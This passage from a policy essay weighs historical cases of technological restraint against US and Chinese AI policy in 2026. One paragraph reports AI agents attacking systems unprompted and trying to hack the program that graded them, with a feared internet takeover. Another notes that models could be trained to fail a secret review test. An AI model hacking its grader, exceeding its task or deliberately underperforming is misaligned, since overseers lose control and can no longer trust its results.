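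Rendall and colleagues add that the United States and China do not yet show the secrecy and tight controls on technology that marked the nuclear race. Hiroshima also showed every government what an atomic bomb could do. The review *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes how that shock made radical ideas respectable for a few years. Between 1944 and 1951, governments seriously considered handing dangerous nuclear work to an international body, an idea that would normally have looked naive. No comparable event has shown leaders what superintelligence could do, so they may feel less pressure to build it than Truman did to build the bomb, and also less pressure to agree on limits.

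A history of only the weapons that states built exaggerates the power of rivalry. It leaves out the countries that could have made an atomic bomb and never tried, and the biological weapons that the United States gave up while the Soviet Union was still its enemy.

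## Technologies that rival states gave up or left alone

In March 1963 four countries had nuclear weapons: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. That month President Kennedy said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975 (Kennedy, *The President's News Conference*, 1963). He could imagine a president in the 1970s facing as many as 25. There were only seven by 1975, even counting India, which had tested one device, and Israel, which has never admitted to having any. There are nine today, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

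Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests and gave these numbers as what might happen without one, so he was not simply wrong. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed that August to stop all tests except underground ones. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) followed in 1968, and most countries eventually promised under it not to acquire nuclear weapons. But Kennedy feared that each country would want the weapon because others had it, which is also the reasoning behind the rivalry argument about superintelligence, and most countries never built one.

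### Why most countries have no bomb

Few of them held back because the bomb was beyond them. Sagan (1996), in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, cites an estimate that about thirty countries had the industry and expertise to build nuclear weapons in a crash programme if they chose to. He compares three explanations of what they chose:

- **Security.** A state builds the bomb when a rival threatens it, unless an ally's bomb will protect it. Each new nuclear state then frightens its neighbours into following.
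- **Domestic politics.** Scientists, officers and politicians push for the bomb because it brings them money, prestige or votes, and states stop when such people lose power.
- **Norms.** Leaders build or renounce the bomb because of what it says about their country. In the 1960s a nuclear test looked like a mark of a great power, but by the 1990s it looked irresponsible.

Sagan thinks security, the explanation for why states build nuclear weapons that is closest to the rivalry argument, fits some cases badly. France built a bomb, but West Germany, Italy, Switzerland and Sweden did not, although the Soviet threat to most such countries was at least as great. India fought a war with China in 1962, and China tested a bomb in 1964. American intelligence thought India could test its own within a few years, but India took ten. Its prime minister thought a bomb too expensive, and its scientists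 and politicians argued about it for years. When Indira Gandhi approved a test in 1974, she gave her defence minister ten days' notice. Her public support rose by a third the following month.

Argentina and Brazil are the best example of two rivals stopping together. Both had nuclear programmes that could eventually have produced weapons, and Argentina had just lost the Falklands War to a nuclear power, which gave it more reason to want the bomb. But new civilian governments in both countries wanted foreign trade more than expensive military-run projects, and in 1990 they jointly renounced the bomb. The next year they set up an agency through which each country's inspectors check the other's nuclear plants. The two had not fought each other since 1828, though, so neither was giving up much protection.

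When Ukraine became independent in 1991, it had over 4,000 Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, although Moscow still controlled their launch. By June 1996 Ukraine had sent them all away, partly because Western governments offered money and threatened economic penalties, and partly because Ukrainian leaders wanted their new state to look respectable. Russia kept its own nuclear weapons and invaded Ukraine in 2014 and again in 2022. A government deciding today whether to give up a powerful technology could reasonably take this as a warning.

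*Examining contending explanatory models of nuclear proliferation* defends the security explanation. It accepts that politics and norms matter, but argues that security concerns shape both. Sweden's decision not to build nuclear weapons shows how hard it is to separate these influences.

### Sweden

A couple of weeks after the bombing of Japan, Sweden's military leaders asked for a report on how their country might use the atomic bomb. Scientists later planned an arsenal of 100 small bombs to use against an invading army, and the state designed its civilian reactors so that they could also produce plutonium for the bombs. When Sweden ended the program in 1968, it could have produced weapons within a few years, according to Jonter (2010), in *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968*.

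*Getting rid of the Swedish bomb* (Jonter, 2019) gives several reasons why Sweden stopped pursuing nuclear weapons. Prime Minister Tage Erlander at first wanted the bomb, but his party was split, so he repeatedly postponed the decision, which gave opponents time to campaign. In 1957, 40% of Swedes supported a Swedish bomb and 36% opposed it, but by 1965 only 17% supported it. The armed forces also lost enthusiasm, because the army and navy expected the air force to get most of the money, and the air force worried that bombs would use up the budget for its new fighter.

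The United States encouraged all this. It cut the price of enriched uranium, which buyers had to promise not to use for weapons. That made it cheaper for Sweden to switch to a type of reactor whose spent fuel was less useful for bombs. The United States also let Sweden buy American missiles, which increased American influence over Swedish plans. Swedish commanders came to believe that the United States would protect Sweden with its nuclear weapons. A 1960 American policy document said that the United States should be prepared to help Sweden against a Soviet attack, but Jonter found no evidence that anybody told the Swedish government.

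Sweden could stop even though the Soviet Union did not hold back in return, because Sweden thought it had a protector. It still values one. Tytti Erasto, a SIPRI researcher, told the German broadcaster DW that Swedish nuclear policy has changed drastically since Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine and Sweden's entry into NATO. In November 2026, Sweden and France held their first joint nuclear-deterrence exercise, without nuclear weapons (Ruitenberg, 2026, *France and Sweden hold first joint nuclear-deterrence exercise*).

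Countries like Sweden could make a similar choice about superintelligence and rely on an American one instead of building their own. Having fewer builders would lower the chance that one of them is reckless. But neither the United States nor China has a stronger ally to rely on, so Sweden's example is weak evidence of what those two would do. How long nuclear restraint will last is also unclear. SIPRI reports that the last three conferences to review the NPT ended without an agreed final document, and that more governments are coming to rely on nuclear weapons.

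### Biological weapons

The United States gave up biological weapons in the middle of the Cold War, even though they seemed able to kill or disable people over huge areas for much less money than nuclear weapons. In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the country would never use them, would destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. He did not make this depend on the Soviet Union doing the same.

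Several things made the decision easier. Germs act slowly, depend on the weather and can spread to the side that released them, so American commanders had little use for them. Nuclear weapons already deterred a Soviet attack. Because biological weapons are cheap, they would have been most valuable to countries that could not afford nuclear ones, so the United States was better off if nobody had them. There was also public anger about the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and about a 1968 accident in which nerve gas from an army test apparently killed thousands of sheep in Utah.

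The Biological Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1972, banned countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and soon greatly expanded a secret programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat, and it was not until 1992 that Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth.

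Nixon's example did not persuade Soviet leaders to stop. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who later moved to the United States, wrote that he and his colleagues did not believe the Americans had really given up their weapons. Without inspectors, an honest promise was hard to tell from a false one. A weapons programme was easy to disguise because much of the equipment that makes vaccines can also grow anthrax. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, calls the Soviet programme the best example that comes to mind of a government secretly doing something most people consider unethical.

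By the early 1980s American officials were publicly accusing the Soviet Union of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States did not go back to making biological weapons. Its reasons for giving them up did not depend on Soviet honesty, so holding back was its best choice whatever the Soviet Union did. A government might reason the same way about superintelligence if it thought the technology was impossible to control, but it would not if it thought a rival's secret project could win that rival permanent dominance.

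### Supersonic airliners and the Moon

In 1962 Britain and France agreed to build Concorde, an airliner that would fly at twice the speed of sound. The Soviet Union was planning one too, the Tupolev Tu-144. Kennedy announced an American competitor in June 1963 because his officials feared that the United States would lose its lead in making airliners. The government was to pay at least three-quarters of its development cost.

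By 1971 the project was expensive and unpopular. People objected to sonic booms, and some scientists worried about damage to the ozone layer. Nixon argued that the country's leadership in aviation was at stake, but the Senate voted 51 to 46 to stop funding it, and Boeing gave up the project.

The Soviet Union and the Anglo-French partnership both kept building supersonic airliners, but the supposed race offered little to gain. The Tu-144 carried passengers for about seven months. Concorde flew from 1976 to 2003, but only the British and French national airlines bought it. The United States, which had dropped out, did best, with Boeing selling its slower 747 all over the world.

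The United States and the Soviet Union raced to land people on the Moon, at least for a few years. At a 1963 news conference, Kennedy said the United States was spending "an enormous sum of money" to keep the Soviet Union from dominating space. The Soviet leadership ordered its own Moon landing the next year. Soviet designers fought each other over money and methods, and their N1 rocket failed in all four test flights between 1969 and 1972. After Americans landed in July 1969, being second would have brought little glory. The Soviet Union turned to space stations, halted work on the N1 in 1974, and denied until the late 1980s that it had been racing.

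American interest faded almost as quickly. The government cancelled three planned landings, and the last astronauts left the Moon in December 1972. No one landed there again in the next fifty years.

The Moon race supports the people who expect a race to superintelligence more than it supports their critics. Two governments spent enormous sums, mostly to impress the world, on something with little direct military or economic use. They stopped racing only after one side had won, and in a race to superintelligence, by then it would already have been built. The Moon race also shows that leaders can lose interest in a goal that recently seemed vital, but the value of landing on the Moon lay mostly in being first. A country that came second to superintelligence could still use it to cure diseases or run factories, so it would have more reason to continue than the Soviet Union did.

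### Cars, electricity and medical trials

Scott Alexander argues in *Most Technologies Aren't Races* that even world-changing technologies rarely had a national winner. Edison got rich from electricity and Ford from cars, but every developed country now has both technologies, and the balance of power between countries hardly changed. Computers were developed in Britain and the United States, but Taiwan is now the world's centre of chip-making.

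Alexander thinks nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or did not. When the United States invented stealth bombers, its enemies had slightly worse aircraft, but when it invented the atomic bomb, they had nothing similar. He expects AI to resemble the stealth bomber unless it suddenly improves itself enormously. A country two years behind would have somewhat worse AI and could steal or copy what it lacked.

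This is a good reason not to race, but it is weaker evidence that states won't. Britain and Germany raced to build battleships before the First World War, even though a country with fewer or older battleships still had a navy. Alexander also wrote that no American car policy was about beating China. Since then the United States has put a 100% tariff on Chinese electric cars and restricted Chinese software in vehicles, partly on security grounds. Governments can start competing over an ordinary product long after its invention.

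In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace lists technologies that people held back even though they seemed valuable, including genetically modified food, fracking, nuclear energy, human cloning and vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. The United States long banned human trials of those vaccines. Grace thinks economic pressure to develop technology is weaker than people assume. For example, Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

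Her most relevant example is the genetic modification of humans. It could make a country more competitive, yet hardly anybody pursues it, even though the countries capable of it have no treaty against it. When a Chinese scientist edited the genes of babies, China imprisoned him. However, a government would have to wait decades for such children to grow up and be useful, whereas AI can be useful within weeks.

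Grace's colleagues have studied three cases in more detail, which AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists along with others that they have not investigated:

| Technology | Estimated value forgone | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling the planet, for example by putting particles in the upper atmosphere | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century | Opposition from scientists and environmental groups |
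| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year | Local protests, accidents and political decisions |
| Deliberately infecting volunteers to test vaccines | $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives, for Covid-19 alone | Ethics boards, which get blamed for harm but get little credit for progress |

These numbers are rough, and Korzekwa doubts that any one country or company could have collected most of the money. If one country cooled the planet, its rivals would benefit too, so each has a reason to let another pay. This incentive may explain the lack of a race better than caution does. By contrast, a company that builds better AI can charge for it, and a country can keep military AI to itself.

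Nuclear power is the most useful of the three for judging whether governments would restrain AI companies. Italy banned it while neighbouring France built dozens of reactors, so a government can forbid a profitable technology that its neighbours keep. But Italy could buy electricity from France, and did not fear that French reactors would let France dominate it.

Countries competed to have the first vaccine during the Covid-19 pandemic, but most regulators still refused to let companies deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines until several had passed ordinary trials. Rivalry did weaken caution in Russia, which approved its vaccine, Sputnik V, before large trials had finished.

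### Did states give up only what they did not want?

A sceptic could say that these cases prove very little, because states mainly abandon technologies they have little use for. Even Grace adds, when she lists nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, that "maybe these just aren't useful". Sagan notes that the norm against chemical weapons grew stronger when generals feared retaliation and thought other weapons worked better.

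The sceptic is largely right about supersonic airliners and American biological weapons. But usefulness is partly a matter of opinion. American officials decided that biological weapons were not worth having, while Soviet officials considered the same diseases and hired many thousands of people to work on them. Swedish officers thought nuclear weapons essential in 1954 but had largely stopped asking for them by 1965, even though the physics had not changed and the Soviet Union was better armed.

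The objection also helps critics of the rivalry argument. If superintelligence would probably destroy whoever built it, then it is not useful, and Grace compares it to machines that nobody builds because they would only do harm. She accepts that people might still build it by mistake. To avoid that, leaders would have to recognise that it was worthless before they had it, and a failed prototype would be harder to understand than an exploding rocket.

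### What the cases have in common

People often explain restraint by low value, high cost, visible danger or the ability to check on others. The main cases had these in different combinations:

| What the state gave up | Low value to that state | High cost | Visible danger | Others could check | Rival stopped too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden's bomb | Yes, once it felt protected | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
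| Argentina's and Brazil's bombs | Yes, to civilian leaders | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| American biological weapons | Yes | No | Partly | No | No |
| The American supersonic airliner | Yes | Yes | Noise and pollution | Yes | No |
| The Soviet Moon landing | Yes, after 1969 | Yes | No | Partly | Only after winning |

Low value to the state is the only reason that appears in every case in the table. The states usually also had a substitute, such as their own or an ally's nuclear weapons, an ordinary airliner or a space station. The table covers a handful of cases chosen because a state stopped, so it cannot show how often states with the same reasons carried on. Still, it suggests that states rarely give up something they badly want just because it is expensive or frightening.

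People who think superintelligence can be controlled see it as valuable. Even if leaders came to see superintelligence itself as worthless, companies could still earn billions from AI well short of it, whereas a half-built Moon rocket is useless.

Substitutes for superintelligence are more promising. If Fearon is right that nuclear weapons would still deter a rival with superintelligence, the United States and China already have a substitute for defence. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* discusses a proposal to get the economic benefits from "tool AI" while avoiding systems that combine generality, autonomy and great ability. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, expects this to mean giving up more than its supporters hope.

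Frontier AI is very expensive, but cost restrains governments less than it did with supersonic airliners. Congress ended Boeing's project by refusing to fund it. AI companies fund their own work, so a government that wanted to stop them would have to ban that work, as Italy did with nuclear power.

The danger of superintelligence is not yet visible. Carlsmith considers a lack of political will the main obstacle to restraint, but thinks political will could grow quickly as AI starts to transform people's lives. Korzekwa finds that opponents of nuclear power still cite past disasters decades later. But the danger of nuclear power grows roughly in proportion to the number of plants, so society can survive an accident and then tighten the rules. A single powerful AI might threaten the whole world, so an accident bad enough to convince everybody could leave no chance to tighten the rules afterward.

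Outsiders can monitor AI development to some extent, because training the most advanced models takes huge numbers of specialised chips. But Korzekwa points out that a data centre training a new AI may look just like one updating a search engine, much as a vaccine plant could hide a weapons programme. The United States could tolerate not knowing what was inside Soviet laboratories because it had another way to deter an attack. A government that expected the first superintelligence to overcome every defence would find the same uncertainty much harder to accept.

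## What the United States government is doing

A government leading a race to superintelligence would probably spend heavily on it, put somebody in charge, keep the work secret, take control of the leading models and deny its rivals the technology they need to catch up. The Manhattan Project had equivalents of all five. American AI policy in December 2026 has some of them, mostly in weak forms that may also have ordinary explanations.

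### The call for a Manhattan Project

The clearest proposal for the government to build AGI came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. Its call for a "Manhattan Project-like program" was the first of 32 recommendations in its November 2024 report, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. The commissioners expected AGI to "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task", and a machine that could do that would be close to superintelligence.

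The commissioners wanted the Pentagon to make the project a national priority, but they expected companies to do much of the work. Leading AI companies would get long-term contracts and funding, according to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*. The headline overstates Congress's role, since the commission only advises Congress.

Congress has shown no public sign of taking the advice. Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), an interview with two commissioners, described broad bipartisan support for outcompeting China, but mainly by leaving the industry alone. The commission's next annual report urged Congress to start a sweeping initiative to stay ahead in quantum technology and AI, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025). The report also proposed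 a single body to run export controls and sanctions.

In March 2026 the commission published a research paper, *Two Loops*, which argues that China could gain an advantage even if American chip controls kept it from training the best AI models. According to the paper, Chinese manufacturers can run freely available models in their factories, which takes less computing power than training, and collect data that makes later systems better. If that is right, reaching AGI first would not settle the rivalry.

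### The Action Plan and the Genesis Mission

The White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. Its three pillars are innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. A commentary in Insurance Journal, *‘AI Action Plan’ Does Not Address AGI, Superintelligence, or Alternate Intelligence* (2025), criticised the plan for leaving out the most advanced forms of AI. The plan is evidence only of a race for better AI and more customers, though a government racing to superintelligence might leave that goal out of a public document.

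Rivalry was already a reason for American AI policy under Joe Biden. Six days before leaving office, his administration announced an order to speed up the building of data centres and power plants for AI. In *Statement by Vice President Harris* (2025), Kamala Harris said the order would maintain America's "competitive advantage" and protect national security. The Trump administration went further at a summit in India in February 2026, where its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected global governance of AI and promoted American technology to other countries, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

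The closest thing to a federal AI project is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025 and compared to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The Department of Energy is to combine government supercomputers, scientific data and AI models into a research platform. The order, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), gave the energy secretary 90 days to identify computers for the mission, including any available through industry partners, and 120 days to identify its first data and models. The platform must follow the government's rules on classified information.

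The Genesis Mission is centrally directed, and some of it may be secret. But its purpose is to speed up science, and an AI that predicts how a new alloy will behave does not need other abilities. The government could later use the same computers and staff to train a more general system, though it would need far more computing power to compete with the leading companies. Trump also could not fund the mission just by signing an order, because Congress controls federal spending.

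### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the task force will coordinate federal efforts to keep America ahead in AI and report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Trump unveils AI task force* that Clayton shares the leadership with Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer protection law. The other members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, also names Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members.

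Nobody has reported that the task force has a budget or any legal power over companies. Trump said it would consult consumers, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, which sounds more like preparation for making policy than for building superintelligent AI. Still, it brings senior officials together under the president, and the government could use it to start a crash programme if it later decided on one.

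The task force's name is weak evidence of its purpose. On 29 September Trump had ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Under that order the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office became the Super Intelligence Office, but its existing programmes continued. Vincent (2026) points out in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the new term does not change existing AI regulations or mean that anyone has reached a technological milestone.

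The renamed office has become more secretive. Its website now lists only two officials, and in November Pentagon spokespersons would not say who was running the Maven Smart System, the military's main AI platform for command and intelligence. But an anonymous source told Vincent that several senior posts were empty, so the office may be hiding a staffing problem rather than a new project. Commanders use Maven, which the company Palantir built, to follow events on the battlefield, so secrecy about it is weak evidence of a superintelligence project.

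### Public and private spending

Federal spending on AI is hard to total because much of it is part of larger programmes and some is classified. But even if the Pentagon's AI budget request had grown tenfold since 2024, the combined capital spending of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta in 2026 would still be about 40 times as large, though not all of that spending is for AI.

The Congressional Research Service estimates that the Manhattan Project took about 0.4% of American GDP in its most expensive year. Brookings projects an AI buildout that would average about nine times that share, so the United States is already spending on the scale of a crash programme. But companies, not the government, are providing nearly all the money and choosing what to build with it.

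A secret federal programme could change this picture, but one large enough to compete with the leading companies would be hard to hide.

### Early access to new models

The government could control superintelligence without paying for it by controlling the companies' models. Trump took a small step in that direction on 2 June 2026, when he signed the executive order he had postponed in May. Under the order, companies may choose to give the government access to certain new models up to 30 days before other partners get them, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*.

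Austin and Barsky (2026), in *Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence Expands Cybersecurity, Federal Oversight*, call the executive order a "notable shift" for an administration that had championed a nearly hands-off approach. But according to the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order does not require companies to submit their models, and it rules out mandatory licences or approval before release. The government can offer companies incentives to cooperate but cannot use the order to block a model's release.

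The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that earlier drafts of the order gave the government 90 days instead of 30. According to a comment in the analysis, David Sacks succeeded in delaying the order but "lost the war", because Trump signed nearly the same document. Some in the industry fear that the voluntary system will become mandatory.

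heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, will use a secret test to decide which models are advanced enough to require review. The government would have good reasons to hide the test even without a race between nations. For example, a company that knew the questions could train its model to fail and avoid the review.

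The government may want more control over the AI that its own forces use. Leodex's *Trump signs executive order to accelerate AI in military and intelligence* describes a memorandum, issued three days after the June order, on deploying AI quickly in the military and intelligence agencies. The memorandum reportedly includes a classified annex and strict rules against modifying these systems without permission. Leodex also calls the 30-day review mandatory, which the other accounts contradict, so it may be wrong about the memorandum too. If its account is accurate, the government wants to control its own AI as it would any weapon, which is much less than controlling what Anthropic or OpenAI builds.

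### Selling chips and withholding them

Denying technology to China is the strongest of the five signs, but even that policy has been inconsistent. In 2025, the Trump administration let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chip to China. That December, Trump said Nvidia could also sell the much better H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue.

A government that wanted Chinese companies to stay dependent on American chips might consider this a good deal. The H200 decision therefore fits a contest for customers better than a race to superintelligence.

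The administration tightened the rules again on 16 November 2026. Until then, a Chinese company that could not legally buy Nvidia's best chips could rent time on them in another country, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) explains. Under the new rule, companies need licences to ship such chips to Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026). Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the rule also restricts sales to outside companies' data centres in countries under American arms embargoes.

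The rule was clearly meant to keep computing power from China, but rivalry does not fully explain its timing. The *Journal* called it "long-awaited" and a sign of how the "Jensen Huang saga" was influencing policy. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026) also connected the rule with the troubles of Nvidia, where Huang is chief executive. House Democrats were seeking records about an investigation involving Nvidia and diverted chips, and lawmakers were examining whether officials had mishandled it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). The rule also came just before Trump was due to meet China's president, Xi Jinping, so it may have been useful in bargaining.

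### A test in September 2026

The permitting claim is hard to test while companies oppose limits, because a government that imposes none may simply be doing what the companies want. But in September 2026, the head of a leading company asked for limits.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies had to slow the pace at which they made AI more capable. One reason was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. The other was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to and had tried to hack the program that graded their work. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar goals could take over the internet.

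Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same sort of access that employees have, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not others did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei thought parts of the second step would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because companies that agree to slow down together could break competition law.

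Amodei wrote that companies could continue training models, so he was not asking for a ban. He also wrote that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger without the United States losing its lead. Sam Altman and Elon Musk expressed similar views, so the government had an unusual chance to impose limits that some of the most powerful people in the industry wanted.

Trump said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in a statement quoted by Rendall and colleagues. According to the Associated Press, he also called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax". He may sincerely believe both, since someone who doesn't believe in the danger has no reason to give up any of America's lead to reduce it.

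The Trump administration's formal response was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of checks they agreed to. The companies should monitor their models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, have an internal team and an outside auditor each check that the monitoring works, and have an independent board committee oversee it all. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves.

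The accord includes something like Amodei's first step, but it sets no limit on the pace of development and has no plan to coordinate with other countries. It mentions that laws might eventually make sense. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

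Trump's tone softened in early November, when he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. He had already said in May that he and Xi had discussed working together on guardrails. But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that although AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. By the end of the month he had not imposed any limits on how fast companies could develop AI.

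The government did what the permitting claim predicts, and Trump gave the predicted reason. But this was a fairly easy test, because Amodei was not asking the government to halt companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called for laws requiring testing and "speed limits" on AI that improves itself, but he described a pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. The best-known advocate of slowing down therefore accepts part of the argument from rivalry. How the president would respond to a serious proposal to stop is unknown, but since his government refused a speed limit, it is unlikely to agree to a ban.

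### Is rivalry the real reason?

Of the five signs, only one is clearly present:

| Sign | Evidence by December 2026 | Present? |
|---|---|---|
| Public money | Spending on science and military AI, but very little compared with private spending | No |
| Central direction | The Genesis Mission, and a task force with no known budget or legal powers | Weakly |
| Secrecy | A secret NSA test and less openness at the Pentagon's AI office | Weakly |
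| Control of the models | Voluntary early access for the government | No |
| Denial of technology to rivals | Limits on chip exports, though some powerful chips are still for sale | Yes, inconsistently |

Export controls can also be a substitute for racing, because a government that slows its rival has less need to hurry. Amodei wants to keep the controls partly for this reason. The United States' actions so far therefore give little support to the claim that rivalry would drive states to build superintelligent AI.

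American officials often cite rivalry as their reason for leaving companies free to build. *US 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead. Two days later Senator Jim Banks called the contest a "moral race", and Representative Brian Mast compared AI to the spider that turned Peter Parker into Spider-Man, because it could create either a superhero or a supervillain. Both men were arguing for export controls.

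Whether rivalry drives the policy is less clear. If China were Trump's only concern, he could have accepted Amodei's plan, which combined slower development with strict chip controls to preserve the American lead. Instead, out of fear of China, he refused to slow American companies, yet he let Nvidia sell China better chips. Both decisions make sense for a president who wants American companies to grow and sell as much as possible. The chip sales are hard to explain by fear of Chinese superintelligence.

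The policy changes in 2026 do not closely follow changes in China either. The accord came after a run of safety failures at American companies, and the November chip rule came after a scandal about an American chipmaker. Rivalry could still explain why the government never limited how fast companies could develop AI, but so could economic growth, rising share prices, lobbying and a dislike of regulation.

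Rivalry is therefore the main stated reason and probably a real one, but not the only one. Trump's condition for accepting guardrails, that they must not leave America far behind China, suggests a better test. If China agreed to comparable limits and the United States could verify its compliance, fear of falling behind would no longer be a good reason to refuse limits. If the government still refused, that would show its other reasons were enough on their own.

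## What the Chinese government is doing

American officials justify their hands-off policy by pointing to China, so their case depends partly on whether anyone in China is trying to build superintelligence. The Communist Party's leaders, the armed forces and the companies that make most of the country's best models may each want something different. Outsiders know much more about the companies than about the other two.

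### The national plans

When the State Council, China's cabinet, published its AI plan in 2017, the government cared most about narrow uses such as facial recognition, self-driving cars and factory automation. According to ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, the government spent only $300 million on its "AI megaproject" and split the money among dozens of small research projects.

It is hard to tell whether Chinese officials have been aiming at AGI, partly because the Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, a system that does several different jobs. The Politburo, the party's top leadership, used the term in spring 2023, a few months after the launch of ChatGPT. ChinaTalk reports that an article in *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, soon explained it as the opposite of specialised AI. The industry ministry then included *tongyong rengong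 zhineng* in a funding round alongside the metaverse and humanoid robots. The ministry wanted data centres with 1,024 AI chips each, at a time when American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

The government's main AI policy since then has been AI Plus, a campaign to spread AI through the economy. The State Council's *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025) sets a target for more than 70% of potential users to have AI agents and smart devices by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. The six priority fields are science and technology, industry, consumption, public wellbeing, governance and international cooperation. Local governments have copied these goals. The Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026) repeats the 90% target and adds a target of 250 billion yuan for the size of the city's AI industry. Officials who have to meet such targets will put their effort into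 factories and hospitals.

The term AGI reappeared in March 2026, when China's legislature adopted a five-year plan for 2026 to 2030. The planners promised to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence", in the translation used by Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*. The consultancy Trivium China calls this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document, in *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*. Qian thinks the earlier reading of the term no longer fits, because the planners listed general-purpose models separately.

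AGI takes up less than half a sentence of China's 140-page five-year plan, according to *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*, from the newsletter AI Safety in China, points out that the plan's word "exploring" implies neither a near date nor confidence in any one method. The planners used more urgent language about technological self-reliance, calling for "extraordinary measures".

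In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China promised 1 trillion yuan, or about $140 billion, over five years. That comes to $28 billion a year, less than 4% of what Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta together were on course to spend in 2026. The money is also meant to cover robotics, new materials and biomanufacturing as well as chips and AI models.

The state does support some research on AGI by name. *迈向通用人工智能* (2026), a brochure from the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), describes how the computer scientist Zhu Songchun returned from the United States in 2020 to found the institute. It set up a national key laboratory for AGI with Peking University in 2023, and the next year it presented Tong Tong, an AI in the form of a little girl. Zhu thinks AI should learn emotions and values by interacting with people. The institute shows that officials will pay for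 long-term research into human-like AI, though on a far smaller scale than a crash programme.

### What the companies want

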